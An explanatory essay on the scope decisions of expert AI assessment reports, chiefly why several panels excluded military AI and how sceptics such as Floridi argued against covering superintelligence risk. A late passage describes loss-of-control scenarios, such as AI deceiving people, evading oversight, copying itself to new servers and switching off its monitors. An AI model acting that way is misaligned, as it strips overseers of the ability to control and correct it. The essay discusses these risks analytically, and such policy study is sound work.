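# What expert AI assessment reports left out, and why

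## What an AI assessment report is and how its scope is set

In an AI assessment report, a panel of experts summarises what researchers know about artificial intelligence (AI) for people who have to make decisions about it. Usually a sponsor, such as a government, a group of governments or a university, asks for the report. The panel's members read the existing literature, argue over what it supports, and record where they agree and disagree. They do little or no new research. The best-known body of this kind outside AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

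AI is a wide subject and expert panels have limited time, so every assessment report leaves things out. Sometimes the sponsor has forbidden a topic, and sometimes the experts thought the evidence was too thin or ran out of time. Readers who see only the finished report often cannot tell why a topic is missing.

### The panels and their readers

In 2008–09 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, brought AI researchers together with scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law. They worked in subgroups on near-term developments, long-term possibilities, and legal and ethical concerns, then met for three days at Asilomar in California to compare findings. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) grew out of that meeting, according to its standing committee's account in *Artificial Intelligence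 and Life in 2030* (2016), an AI100 report. AI100 is an endowed series at Stanford University with a new assessment every five years for at least a century.

Stanford's HAI institute administers the AI100 series of reports. A seventeen-member panel led by the computer scientist Peter Stone wrote the first. The second followed in 2021, and its message, according to Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils*, was that the field had reached a turning point and people now had to attend to AI's everyday uses and abuses. Michael Wooldridge chaired the third, which came out in November 2026 and covers twelve standing questions and two "deep dives" (Stanford HAI, 2026).

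In Europe the sponsor was the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2018 it appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in April 2019. Unlike the other reports discussed here, the guidelines are more a set of principles and a checklist for developers than a survey of evidence.

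The International AI Safety Report began at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments agreed to support it. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, became its chair. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 contributing experts. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100.

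UN member states created the newest panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of any nationality. The panel published its preliminary report (2026) in July of that year, four months after its first meeting.

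These panels write for different readers. The 2016 AI100 panel wrote for the general public, industry, governments at every level, and AI researchers and their funders. Bengio's team writes for policymakers and times its editions to international summits. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote for government delegates at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, who had five days with the report before the opening session. The next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

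A report's scope includes whether it recommends policies, as well as which subjects it covers. The safety report and the UN report do not recommend policies, but the 2016 AI100 panel did recommend some, such as more technical expertise in government and more money for research on fairness, security and privacy.

### General-purpose, narrow and open-weight AI

Some of the most consequential scope decisions turn on what kind of AI a panel means.

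Narrow AI is built for one task or a few similar ones, such as looking for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina or flagging suspicious card payments. General-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, can perform a wide variety of tasks or be adapted to do so.

In 2016 the AI100 panel looked at several definitions of AI and concluded that no "general purpose" AI yet existed, since each application took years of specialised work. Nine years later Bengio limited a report to general-purpose AI, on the grounds that it had advanced especially fast and that researchers understood its risks less well. A panel that writes only about general-purpose AI leaves out most face recognition, credit scoring and medical image analysis without having to name them. The UN panel made general-purpose systems its main topic but kept some narrow ones in scope.

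An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. These parameters, or weights, are the very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The developer of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service or an approved one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with some of what other developers would need to rebuild them, such as the training data. With the weights alone, developers can adapt a model but not reproduce it.

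A hospital or ministry running an open-weight model can keep sensitive data on its own machines, and the producer cannot cut off its access. The producer also cannot see how people use the model. The UN panel rated developers' ability to limit misuse of open-weight models as "almost none", because others can fine-tune them (train them further on new examples) to remove the safeguards. It rated that ability for proprietary models as "maximum but currently insufficient".

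### Where a topic can drop out

The table sets the reports side by side.

| Report | Year | Sponsor | Size of panel | Who set the scope | Main stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100, first report | 2016 | Stanford University (endowed study) | 17 | Standing committee, then the panel | Military uses; life outside a typical North American city |
| EU High-Level Expert Group, ethics guidelines | 2019 | European Commission | 52 | Commission, then the group | Compliance with existing law |
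| AI100, second report | 2021 | Stanford University (endowed study) | 17 | Standing committee | Boundary follows the standing questions |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition (Bengio) | 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley summit; UK government as host | 96 | Governments, then chair and writers | Narrow AI; full account of benefits; policy advice |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition (Bengio and colleagues) | 2026 | As above | Over 100 | As above | Narrow AI; broader harms such as bias and privacy; policy advice |
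| UN preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 | Member states, then the panel | Military AI; policy advice |

The panel sizes are not quite comparable. The figures of 17, 40 and 52 count full members, while those for the safety report include government-nominated advisers who commented on drafts. The 2026 writing team had a little over 30 people.

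In nearly every row more than one party set the scope, and each of them had a chance to remove something.

The sponsor first writes a mandate, also known as terms of reference or a charge, which sets out what a panel may and may not study. Diplomats negotiated the mandate for the UN panel. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), a civil-society account, reports that Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, which went from an outline in February 2025 through a first draft and four revisions to adoption on 26 August. In the June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the exclusion of military AI applied to the resolution itself. By the United Nations draft of July, negotiators had extended it to everything the panel does. Member states also told the panel to synthesise existing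 research, which leaves little room for a topic that nobody has studied yet.

AI100 has no government client, so a standing committee does the sponsor's job. The seven members of the 2015 committee considered asking for a survey of AI's subfields, a study of one technology such as machine learning, or a look at particular applications. They chose "AI and Life in 2030", then narrowed it to large cities, and then to a typical North American city, because cities vary so much around the world and a first panel could cover only a limited amount. The exclusion of military uses was "one consequence" of that last step, and nobody had to argue that they were unimportant or too sensitive. The panel then narrowed the scope further, to the eight domains it thought most important, including transport, healthcare, education and entertainment. Finance, farming and scientific research got no chapter. AI100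 now puts the same standing questions to a new panel every five years, which makes it harder for a topic to disappear between editions unnoticed.

The chair and the writers then decide what to cover, with as much freedom as the mandate gives them. Bengio and colleagues state that the safety report's writing team had full discretion over its content. The UN panel claims the same discretion within its mandate, and used it to concentrate on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks. The two teams overlap. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and at least four other members of the UN panel had written for or advised the safety report. This overlap makes it easier to divide the work sensibly, but it also means that the two teams' choices about what to leave out are not independent.

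Deadlines also limit what a report can cover. Writing on the 2025 safety report stopped on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI released early test results showing that its new model, o3, was well ahead of earlier models in programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio could only add a chair's note at the front, warning that AI had become more capable since the risk assessments were written.

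Reviewers can also persuade the writers to drop a topic. Subject specialists read early drafts of the safety report. A consolidated draft then goes to the government nominees, to senior academic advisers, and to civil-society groups and companies, which in 2026 included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers take up comments "where appropriate", so a reviewer can press for a cut but cannot order one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a much stronger form of review for the UN panel, in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes, amend the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote on each change, and approve the final text. Under that design, a large enough coalition could have struck out a topic after the scientists had written it up. The UN did not adopt it, and according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel's findings are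 not subject to UN review or approval.

If a panel needs every member's signature, a few determined objectors can get a passage removed by refusing to sign. The UN panel loosened this requirement by publishing on the basis of "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. Bengio likewise acknowledged that the 2025 contributors still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. These approaches weaken a lone objector's power to block a passage, but probably not a large group's. Outsiders can rarely see what a panel gave up to reach agreement.

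### Four forms of omission

These decisions leave different traces in the finished report:

- A stated exclusion is a topic that the report or its mandate puts out of scope. Example: the 2016 AI100 report and military uses of AI.
- A deletion in drafting is a topic that was in a draft and that the panel removed before publication. Example: the EU group gave up the phrase "red lines", for uses of AI that nobody should pursue, in favour of "critical concerns".
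- A narrowing between editions is a topic that one edition covers and the next drops. Example: the International AI Safety Report had a chapter on copyright in 2025 and none in 2026.
- An evidence gap is a topic that the report does cover, but on which the panel declines to draw a confident conclusion. Example: the UN panel on what AI will do to the labour market.

When a report states an exclusion, readers at least know to look elsewhere. They usually learn of a deletion only if a member talks or someone publishes the drafts. Readers can spot a narrowing by comparing the two editions, or if the writers disclose it, as Bengio's team did in a footnote. Evidence gaps are barely omissions, because the report does mention the topic. They belong on the list because a busy official may read "we cannot yet say" as "nothing to worry about".

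One topic can fall under two of these headings. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI treats the misuse of chemical and biological technologies by non-state groups as an evidence gap, but considers the military aspects of the subject outside its mandate.

### When an omission is decisive

Leaving something out is not a fault in itself. An omission is decisive if it meets three conditions:

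1. The topic later drove major decisions or events.
2. It was foreseeable, when the panel was writing, that the topic would matter.
3. Covering it would plausibly have changed what readers did.

Laws, budgets, wars and court rulings show whether a topic drove events. Documents from the time, such as warnings by other experts or by the panel itself, show whether it was foreseeable. Foreseeability is easy to establish for the 2016 report, because its preface mentions "potentially destabilizing developments and deployments" right after setting military uses aside. The condition about readers is the hardest to judge, since nobody can rerun the years with a different report. It helps to ask who the readers were, whether they had the power to act, and whether they could find the same information elsewhere. A defence ministry, for example, does not depend on a Stanford study of city life to learn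 about drones.

The test is easy to misuse with hindsight. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the third AI100 panel's main points, including that military AI has become "a transformative force in active conflicts" and that risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging. These points are evidence only of whether the topics came to matter, even if they make the 2016 report look bad. That report excluded military uses and assured readers that no race of superhuman robots was on the horizon. The 2026 panel also observed that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be today. This partly excuses the earlier panels, but what those few people were writing at the time is relevant evidence.

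The o3 results are an example of an omission that was nobody's fault. They were important enough that policymakers would have wanted them in the main text, but the writers could not assess figures that OpenAI had not yet released.

Every chapter a panel adds takes space and time from another, and panels also make mistakes about what to include. The 2016 panel put transport first among its domains and expected self-driving vehicles to make traffic jams and parking problems obsolete by 2030. A fair judgment of panels' choices would also count the topics they left out that never came to anything, but nobody keeps a list of those.

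## The case for leaving military AI to other bodies

The AI100 panel of 2016, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, and the UN panel in 2026 all put military AI out of scope. Each dealt with the subject in only a few sentences, so the best case for leaving it out has to draw on the panels' circumstances as well as their writing. That case applies much better to some of them than to others.

### Forums, secrecy and consent

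Governments already have places to discuss military AI. They have discussed autonomous weapon systems for about a decade, mostly in Geneva under a 1981 treaty on conventional weapons, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly opened a second set of talks in New York, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. A general panel on AI would probably know less about weapons than the delegates to these talks. Its chapter on them would also give any government that disliked how the Geneva talks were going an excuse to say it was waiting for the scientists.

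Talks between governments do not replace an assessment, though. In June 2025 the UN secretary-general reported on military uses of AI, focusing on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (United Nations, 2025), summarises states' submissions "without prejudice to their individual positions". Readers can learn from it what governments think, but not which views the evidence supports.

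The Geneva talks also left out part of military AI for most of that decade. According to SIPRI, policymakers began paying more attention to military AI in general, rather than just autonomous weapons, in 2023. In 2016 a panel could have pointed to the talks for weapons that choose their own targets, but hardly for software that helps officers plan attacks or sift intelligence.

Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Assessment panels work from published research, and armed forces publish little about how well their systems perform. Bengio's team looked for sources that describe their methods clearly and discuss their own limitations, which a defence ministry's press release about a new drone does not do. Spending is also hard to measure. *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?*, a chapter of AI100's 2021 report, puts US government spending on AI research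 in 2020 at about $1.5 billion, but that figure covers only unclassified work. A panel that relied on open sources would also learn most about the armed forces that disclose most, and might criticise them for faults that other forces keep secret.

AI companies are secretive too, however. Bengio and the other writers noted that companies know more about their systems than governments and outside researchers do, and still wrote more than 200 pages. Secrecy is a better reason for a panel to report an evidence gap than to say nothing about military AI. The panel could say in one sentence that outsiders cannot tell how often a targeting system picks out the wrong person.

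The case is strongest where a panel needs the consent of governments, as the UN's does. The General Assembly created the panel, relies partly on voluntary contributions to support it, and may decide whether it continues during the session that opens in September 2027. Its members include people from the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan. They serve in a personal capacity, but a finding that one of those countries had unreliable targeting software would be awkward for all of them. Governments that feared such findings could have refused to create the panel, or could now withhold data and money from it. On this view, member states agreed to leave out military AI in order to get a panel that could report on other uses.

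A panel would also find it hard to write about these weapons without seeming to take sides. The AI100 panel recorded that by 2021 many smaller countries had endorsed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and NATO countries generally argued that the law of armed conflict already regulated them well enough. Any finding on whether such a weapon can distinguish a soldier from a civilian would help one side or the other.

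The consent argument does not apply to AI100, which has no government client. It applies only partly to the safety report. Governments sponsored that report and nominated its advisers, but Bengio wrote in the foreword that the UK government had agreed to the scientists' "complete independence".

Another argument for separate treatment is that civilian remedies do not carry over well to military AI. Someone refused a loan by a bank's software may be able to ask for an explanation or complain to a regulator, but someone misidentified by a targeting system cannot. Stop Killer Robots' campaign report *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) accepts that civilian oversight is difficult to apply in the military sphere, but does not conclude that the two subjects should be treated separately. It argues that when states recognise serious risks in civilian AI, they validate the parallel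 concerns about military AI.

If that is right, it weakens both sides of the argument. A civilian panel's findings about opaque models, or about people who trust a machine too readily, would be partial evidence about weapons too, so the panel would have less excuse for leaving out military AI. But readers would also lose less from the omission, because a competent defence official could apply the findings to weapons.

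### The 2016 study and the typical North American city

AI100's original list of topics included warfare. In the study's founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), Eric Horvitz pointed out that weapon systems had used AI methods for decades to advise commanders, navigate and find targets. He asked what new kinds of autonomy in targeting might emerge "on all sides" under competitive pressure, and what conventions might govern them. A year later, Horvitz sat on the Standing Committee that wrote the first panel's charge, which left out warfare.

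In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018), who chaired the committee and the panel, explain how they arrived at the charge. The founders had expected to spend several years shaping the project, choosing a focal topic and recruiting a panel, but within a few months AI was attracting so much public interest that they compressed the schedule. The panel settled its topics online and then drafted the sections of its report in a single day, at a conference in February 2016.

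The committee chose cities because it expected many AI technologies to come together there, and it kept to North American cities partly because the schedule was tight. The charge was to consider what advances were possible over fifteen years, how they might influence daily life in those cities, and what scientific and legal work they would need.

These were sensible ways to make a large subject manageable, and none of them concerned weapons. Grosz and Stone attribute the omission of military uses to the focus on "urban life", but the choice of North America, where the typical city was not at war, probably mattered more. A committee that had picked Aleppo or Donetsk in 2015, when both were at war, could hardly have left armies out of its account of daily life.

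Even within that city, the boundary separated closely related uses. The AI100 panel expected drones to deliver shopping, and in its chapter on public safety and security, it discussed software that predicts crime for the police. It therefore covered drones and prediction software when shops or police used them, but not when an army did.

To its credit, the committee stated the exclusion in the preface and added that it did not mean to play the subject down. Two years later, Grosz and Stone wrote that the committee expected future panels to consider military applications. The committee meant to postpone the subject, and readers could check whether the next edition covered it.

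### What the 2021 panel restored

The second panel's charge covered people and societies worldwide, so it no longer had a focus on the city as a reason to leave out military AI. In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the Standing Committee still singled out military AI as a topic that the report did not fully cover. The committee wrote that the topic was now "a key case study" in one chapter, but that "vigorous discussions of the subject are still continuing worldwide and opinions are evolving."

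That explanation differs from the one given in 2016, and it is not very good. Opinions were evolving on most of what the 2021 panel wrote about, including face recognition and the regulation of social media. An unsettled debate is a normal reason to ask experts for an assessment. The committee may only have meant to warn readers that the case study would date quickly. Either way, dropping the city focus did not automatically bring military AI back.

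The case study runs to three paragraphs, about 300 words, in the chapter on what governments should do. The AI100 panel defined lethal autonomous weapon systems as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It noted that dozens of countries had operated limited versions for decades, such as the close-in guns that defend warships. It explained that governments struggle to define the category because ordinary munitions also contain more and more AI, and it set out the disagreement over a ban. In a footnote, the panel added that China had endorsed a ban in theory but defined the weapons so narrowly that a ban would miss the systems that worry many people.

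The panel predicted that armed forces would use more AI in training, logistics and surveillance whatever happened to autonomous weapons. It welcomed the use of AI to clear mines, and advised governments to build the expertise to set safety and reliability standards. It did not discuss software that recommends targets to a human commander.

The case study is informative for its length and fair to both camps, and the panel wrote it from open sources. That counts against the idea that secrecy leaves a civilian panel with nothing to say. It helped that one of the seventeen members was Michael C. Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania. The case study cites an introduction to autonomy in weapons that he wrote with Paul Scharre. A panel recruited to write about North American cities would have had less reason to include someone with his expertise.

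The panel also annotated the 2016 report to show what had changed. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa, Berger and colleagues, 2021) summarises these notes and describes the restored material modestly, as "several comments" on geopolitics and international security. Its examples are that countries regulate AI differently, that governments treat an "AI race" as a matter of national security, that feelings about military applications influence what some scientists choose to study, and that US defence money helped to produce some of the most important recent advances. Most of these concern how armed forces and rivalry affect AI research. The summary leaves out the case study on autonomous weapons, the part of the 2021 report that most directly addresses AI's effects on war.

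Littman and colleagues also write that the 2016 panel considered military applications out of scope. Grosz and Stone, the two chairs, give a more detailed account, tracing the exclusion to the theme that the Standing Committee chose before the panel began its work. The 2016 preface does not identify who made the decision, stating only that military applications "were deemed to be outside the scope".

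### The 2025 safety report and "other fora"

The 2025 International AI Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI. In the introduction, Bengio and the other writers gave examples of the narrow AI they were leaving out, including systems used in medicine, advertising and banking, and acknowledged that narrow AI can cause harm through biased hiring decisions or car crashes. Armed forces use narrow AI too, they noted, for instance in lethal autonomous weapon systems. They wrote that such topics "are covered in other fora" and that the scope of any future reports was not yet decided.

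The passage does not name the other forums, and a reader in a health ministry might not know about the arms talks in Geneva, as a reader in a foreign ministry would. It is also unclear whether "such topics" means military AI in particular, because it could equally mean hiring and car crashes.

The larger difficulty is the team's own definition. According to Bengio, a general-purpose model adapted for a narrower set of tasks still counts as general-purpose. Suppose an army takes the model behind a chatbot and trains it further to summarise intelligence reports or rank possible targets. That model is in scope under this definition, and the passage about narrow AI does not exclude it. Yet none of the report's chapters on risk is about military use. The stated reason explains why the report omits drones with purpose-built image recognition, but not why it omits military chatbots.

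How much this matters depends on what armed forces were using when the writing stopped in December 2024. Much of it was narrow AI. But by 2025, according to SIPRI, policymakers were paying particular attention to decision-support systems because of their reported use in Gaza and Ukraine, and wider discussion of AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis had begun two years earlier. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper published four months after the safety report, lists battlefield platforms that help with targeting in real time among the AI systems already in service. It argues that rules written for conventional autonomous weapons do not deal with the problems of modern AI, such as decisions that are hard to interpret. An army could adapt a general-purpose model to sift intelligence and rank targets,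 so the claim that military AI is narrow AI was likely to date quickly, even if it fairly described many weapons then in service.

The team covered some subjects that interest armies, including cyber offence and biological and chemical attacks, which had sections under the heading of malicious use. It also drew on evidence about narrow AI systems where that helped. It set its scope by type of technology, so in principle the scope included a government hacker using a chatbot but not a drone with a single-purpose vision system.

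### How the UN's limit tightened

The UN panel's limit to non-military AI comes from the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the agreement on digital policy in which member states decided to create the panel. The draft of 26 June 2024 aimed at "an inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future for all", with no exception for armed forces. The next draft went out that summer under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. It added "in the non-military domain" to the end of the paragraph, and those words remained in the text that states adopted in September.

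On 1 July 2024, a few days after the June draft, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on helping countries to build AI capacity. The resolution states that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". Almost the same wording appeared a year later, when states were negotiating the panel's terms of reference.

| Text | Date | What the non-military limit applies to |
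|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact, revision 2 | 26 June 2024 | No limit |
| Global Digital Compact, revision 3 | Summer 2024 | The Compact's objectives, principles, commitments and actions |
| Panel's terms of reference, revision 2 | First half of 2025 | The Compact only |
| Panel's terms of reference, revision 3 | 24 June 2025 | "This resolution" |
| Panel's terms of reference, revision 4 | 17 July 2025 | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue |
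| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | As in revision 4 |

Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly's draft terms mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Compact. A cautious reader might have inferred that the same limit applied to the panel, since it was one of the Compact's commitments, but the phrase could also have been read as background.

Revision 3 of the UN General Assembly draft applied the limit to the new resolution. It stated that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain and, in wording taken from resolution 78/311, that it "does not touch" military development or use. This still left a gap, because a resolution that doesn't mention weapons can create a body that later studies them.

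Revision 4 of the UN General Assembly draft closed the gap by applying the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as well as to the resolution. It also changed "focuses on" to "limited to", which leaves less room for exceptions. It replaced "does not touch the development or use" with "do not refer to", so the clause now covered AI for military purposes in general, and on a literal reading the panel should not mention the subject. States made no substantive changes to the clause between July and August.

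Revision 3 also made the panel more independent. It turned a request that candidates disclose conflicts of interest into a requirement, and it barred UN employees from membership. Member states made these changes while narrowing what the panel could work on, but the drafts do not show whether anyone traded one for the other.

The UN General Assembly put the limit in an unusual place for something so important, the preamble of resolution 79/325, in a clause that begins "bearing in mind". A resolution's preamble gives background and reasons, while its numbered paragraphs carry the decisions. None of the twelve numbered paragraphs mentions military AI, and the one that sets the panel's task calls for assessments of the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", without qualification.

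The panel has not argued that only the numbered paragraphs bind it. That argument would have been weak, since the clause names the panel's own activities, and reckless, since the same states will decide on the panel's future. The United Nations, in its published answers to common questions, also gives the panel's scope as the non-military domain. But the drafting would let states lift the limit later without rewriting any of the panel's tasks.

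Neither the final resolution nor the drafts, which are consolidated texts, identifies the delegation that asked for the limit. The borrowed formula is a weak clue. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* labels resolution 78/311 the "China" AI resolution, which might suggest that China proposed reusing the wording. But diplomats often reuse agreed language, because states that have accepted a phrase once find it hard to object to it the next time, so any delegation could have proposed it. The United States, Russia and several NATO members had their own reasons for keeping a new scientific body away from their weapons. Delegations' statements during the negotiations may settle the question.

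### Section 4.2 and chemical and biological misuse

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explained the exclusion in three sentences of its July 2026 report, under the heading "Scope of mandate". It wrote that it had not addressed military applications or lethal autonomous weapons, and quoted the clause from the resolution. It added that, "for this reason", it also considered the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies to be outside its mandate, to the extent that this concerns the military domain.

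The resolution does not mention chemistry or biology, so this last step is the panel's own interpretation. It is reasonable, because a government that used AI to design a nerve agent for its army would be using AI for military purposes. The panel kept misuse by non-state groups in the report, listing it as an evidence gap.

In practice the two halves are hard to separate. Studies of whether a model helps people make a pathogen measure what the model can do, and the result is much the same whether the user works for a terrorist group or a ministry. A group that a government secretly supports would fall on both sides of the line. The panel warns that AI is lowering the expertise such work requires. That warning therefore also applies to states with small weapons programmes, although the panel does not present it that way. Section 4.2 draws no similar line for cyberattacks, where armies and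 criminals also use many of the same tools.

Readers could easily miss the exclusion, which appears on page 45, just before the reference list, and is not mentioned in the executive summary. The summary warns about what "novice private actors" might do with AI, but a reader who does not know the mandate cannot tell why that passage mentions only private actors. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published the summary in all six official UN languages but lists the full report only in English and French. A delegate who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could have read everything listed in that language without learning that military AI was out of scope.

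The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may not stay within the limit permanently. It plans further briefs on subjects including space, courts and financial markets, and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

### Which reasons are about military AI

The panels gave three kinds of reason for excluding military AI, based on a setting, a type of technology and a mandate. Only the reason based on technology is about whether an assessment of AI ought to cover military uses.

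The 2016 committee's reason for leaving out military AI was about where to start. It had a few months to work, so beginning with North American cities was defensible. But it never claimed that military AI was unimportant, too secret or better left to others, so someone who agreed with its reasoning could still have thought that a second panel should begin with weapons.

Bengio's team left out narrow AI because general-purpose AI is progressing rapidly and its risks are less familiar. Those are sound reasons, but they don't justify leaving out an army's use of a chatbot, which is general-purpose AI. The team also said that other forums covered the rest. That is true, but the claim would have been more persuasive if the team had named those forums and said whether any of them assesses evidence.

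The UN panel said it left out military AI because its terms of reference excluded the topic. Nobody can fault it for following them, but readers can't tell from this explanation whether the topic is minor, unknowable or merely forbidden. The member states that imposed the limit gave no reason for it in the resolution either. Consent is probably the best defence of the limit, and secrecy the next best, but none of the three panels mentioned either in its explanation.

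## The case for leaving out risks the evidence cannot yet support

Lack of evidence is the main reason sceptics give for leaving out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task, and the risk that it will escape human control or cause human extinction. None of the panels that left out military AI gave this reason. A panel cannot give orders, and officials listen to it because they believe it reports what researchers know. If it puts guesses about extinction beside findings about biased hiring software, officials may trust the findings less. They may also turn their attention to the guesses and away from people harmed by existing systems, who need it more.

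A panel that followed this argument strictly would say nothing about superintelligence. Three well-known early reports instead raised the subject briefly and called it unlikely or remote.

### Raised and dismissed

The AAAI, Horvitz's scientific society, asked its 2008–09 panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". So the subject was within the panel's remit, and its long-term subgroup took it up.

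In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which computers repeatedly design computers more intelligent than themselves until they far surpass people. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. A subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm", and focusing on shorter-term problems.

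Horvitz and Selman's interim report does little to explain the panel's comfort. The closest it comes to a reason is a contrast with the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. They met because their field was changing alarmingly fast, whereas AI researchers in 2009 openly found their own progress a little disappointing. Disappointing progress was fair evidence that superintelligence was not close, but it had no bearing on whether superintelligence was possible. Some panellists wanted more work on defining an intelligence explosion, and the panel generally supported research on checking how complex systems behave. About five years later, Selman recalled in his slides *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen no great urgency, but said that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work.

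The first AI100 panel was not asked to consider superintelligence and gave it no chapter, but it still made two different claims about it. In the executive summary, the panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own or was likely to do so soon. The word "imminent" limits that claim to the near future. In the overview two pages later, the panel wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". This is a claim about what anyone could ever build, and the overview gives no argument for it. The panel did have a practical reason to reassure people, because it thought a fearful society would slow AI down or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making it safe.

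US officials gave the third verdict a month after the AI100 report. The National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) after five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. The report spends about a page on superintelligence and concludes that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". The council reasoned more carefully than the two expert panels. It argued that in the near to medium term the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears were justified. Work on today's security, privacy and safety problems would build the capacity to handle larger ones, if the government also funded long-term research.

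The council also wanted officials to watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report them to senior leaders. President Barack Obama took much the same view in an interview that appears in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from superintelligence. Obama had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, but he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was coming.

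These three verdicts are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be, because many of the same people were involved. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. Five of them later sat on the seventeen-member AI100 panel, and four sat on the seven-member committee that wrote its charge. One of the five, Oren Etzioni, also opened the White House workshops. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, he argued there that people had ample time to deal with long-term concerns later.

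### Floridi's case against worrying

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has made a fuller case than any of the panels did. He made it briefly in a *Financial Times* column, *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, and in a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, and at greatest length in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022).

Floridi accepts that superintelligence is logically possible, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction, but he thinks this shows almost nothing. Bertrand Russell imagined a china teapot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can disprove that it exists, but nobody has a reason to believe in it either. An earthquake "could" happen in Japan in a much stronger sense. Floridi wants evidence that superintelligence could happen in that stronger sense, which would have to be something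 in current or foreseeable computer science that makes it even remotely plausible.

He does not accept trend lines as evidence, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. He borrows a joke from *The Economist*, which projected the weight gain of farmed turkeys since 1929 forward until the birds were bigger than the planet. He also rejects the argument that experts once thought flying was impossible too, since the same reasoning would support a belief in immortality.

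Floridi also objects to worry about superintelligence on moral grounds, calling it "irresponsibly distracting" and a preoccupation of rich countries while some 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water. He thinks the serious danger is that people will misuse ordinary digital technology.

Floridi would not have been satisfied with the White House report, because he complains that experts who answer "not yet" or "not for a long time" do harm. If a hostile machine were only a long way off, he argues, people ought to panic. So the sceptics disagree. If superintelligence is merely distant, as the council thought, a government should keep checking how distant it is, but there is nothing to check if we have no more reason to expect it than to believe in Russell's teapot.

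The weakest part of Floridi's case is its heavy reliance on the word "intelligence". He holds that present and foreseeable machines have none, but that they can still do a growing number of tasks successfully, often better than people. But a machine doesn't need to understand anything to be dangerous. In their chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues define deception, evading oversight and the other relevant abilities purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness. Software that copied itself to new servers and switched off its monitors would be a serious problem even if it had no inner life. Floridi's argument works well against the film scenario of robots that wake up and rebel, but much less well against loss of control as the safety report describes it.

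His claim about distraction may be true, but he does not measure the distraction. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the council's reasoning, because if the same policies address both near and distant risks, discussing the distant ones should not draw much attention from the near ones.

### The evidence dilemma

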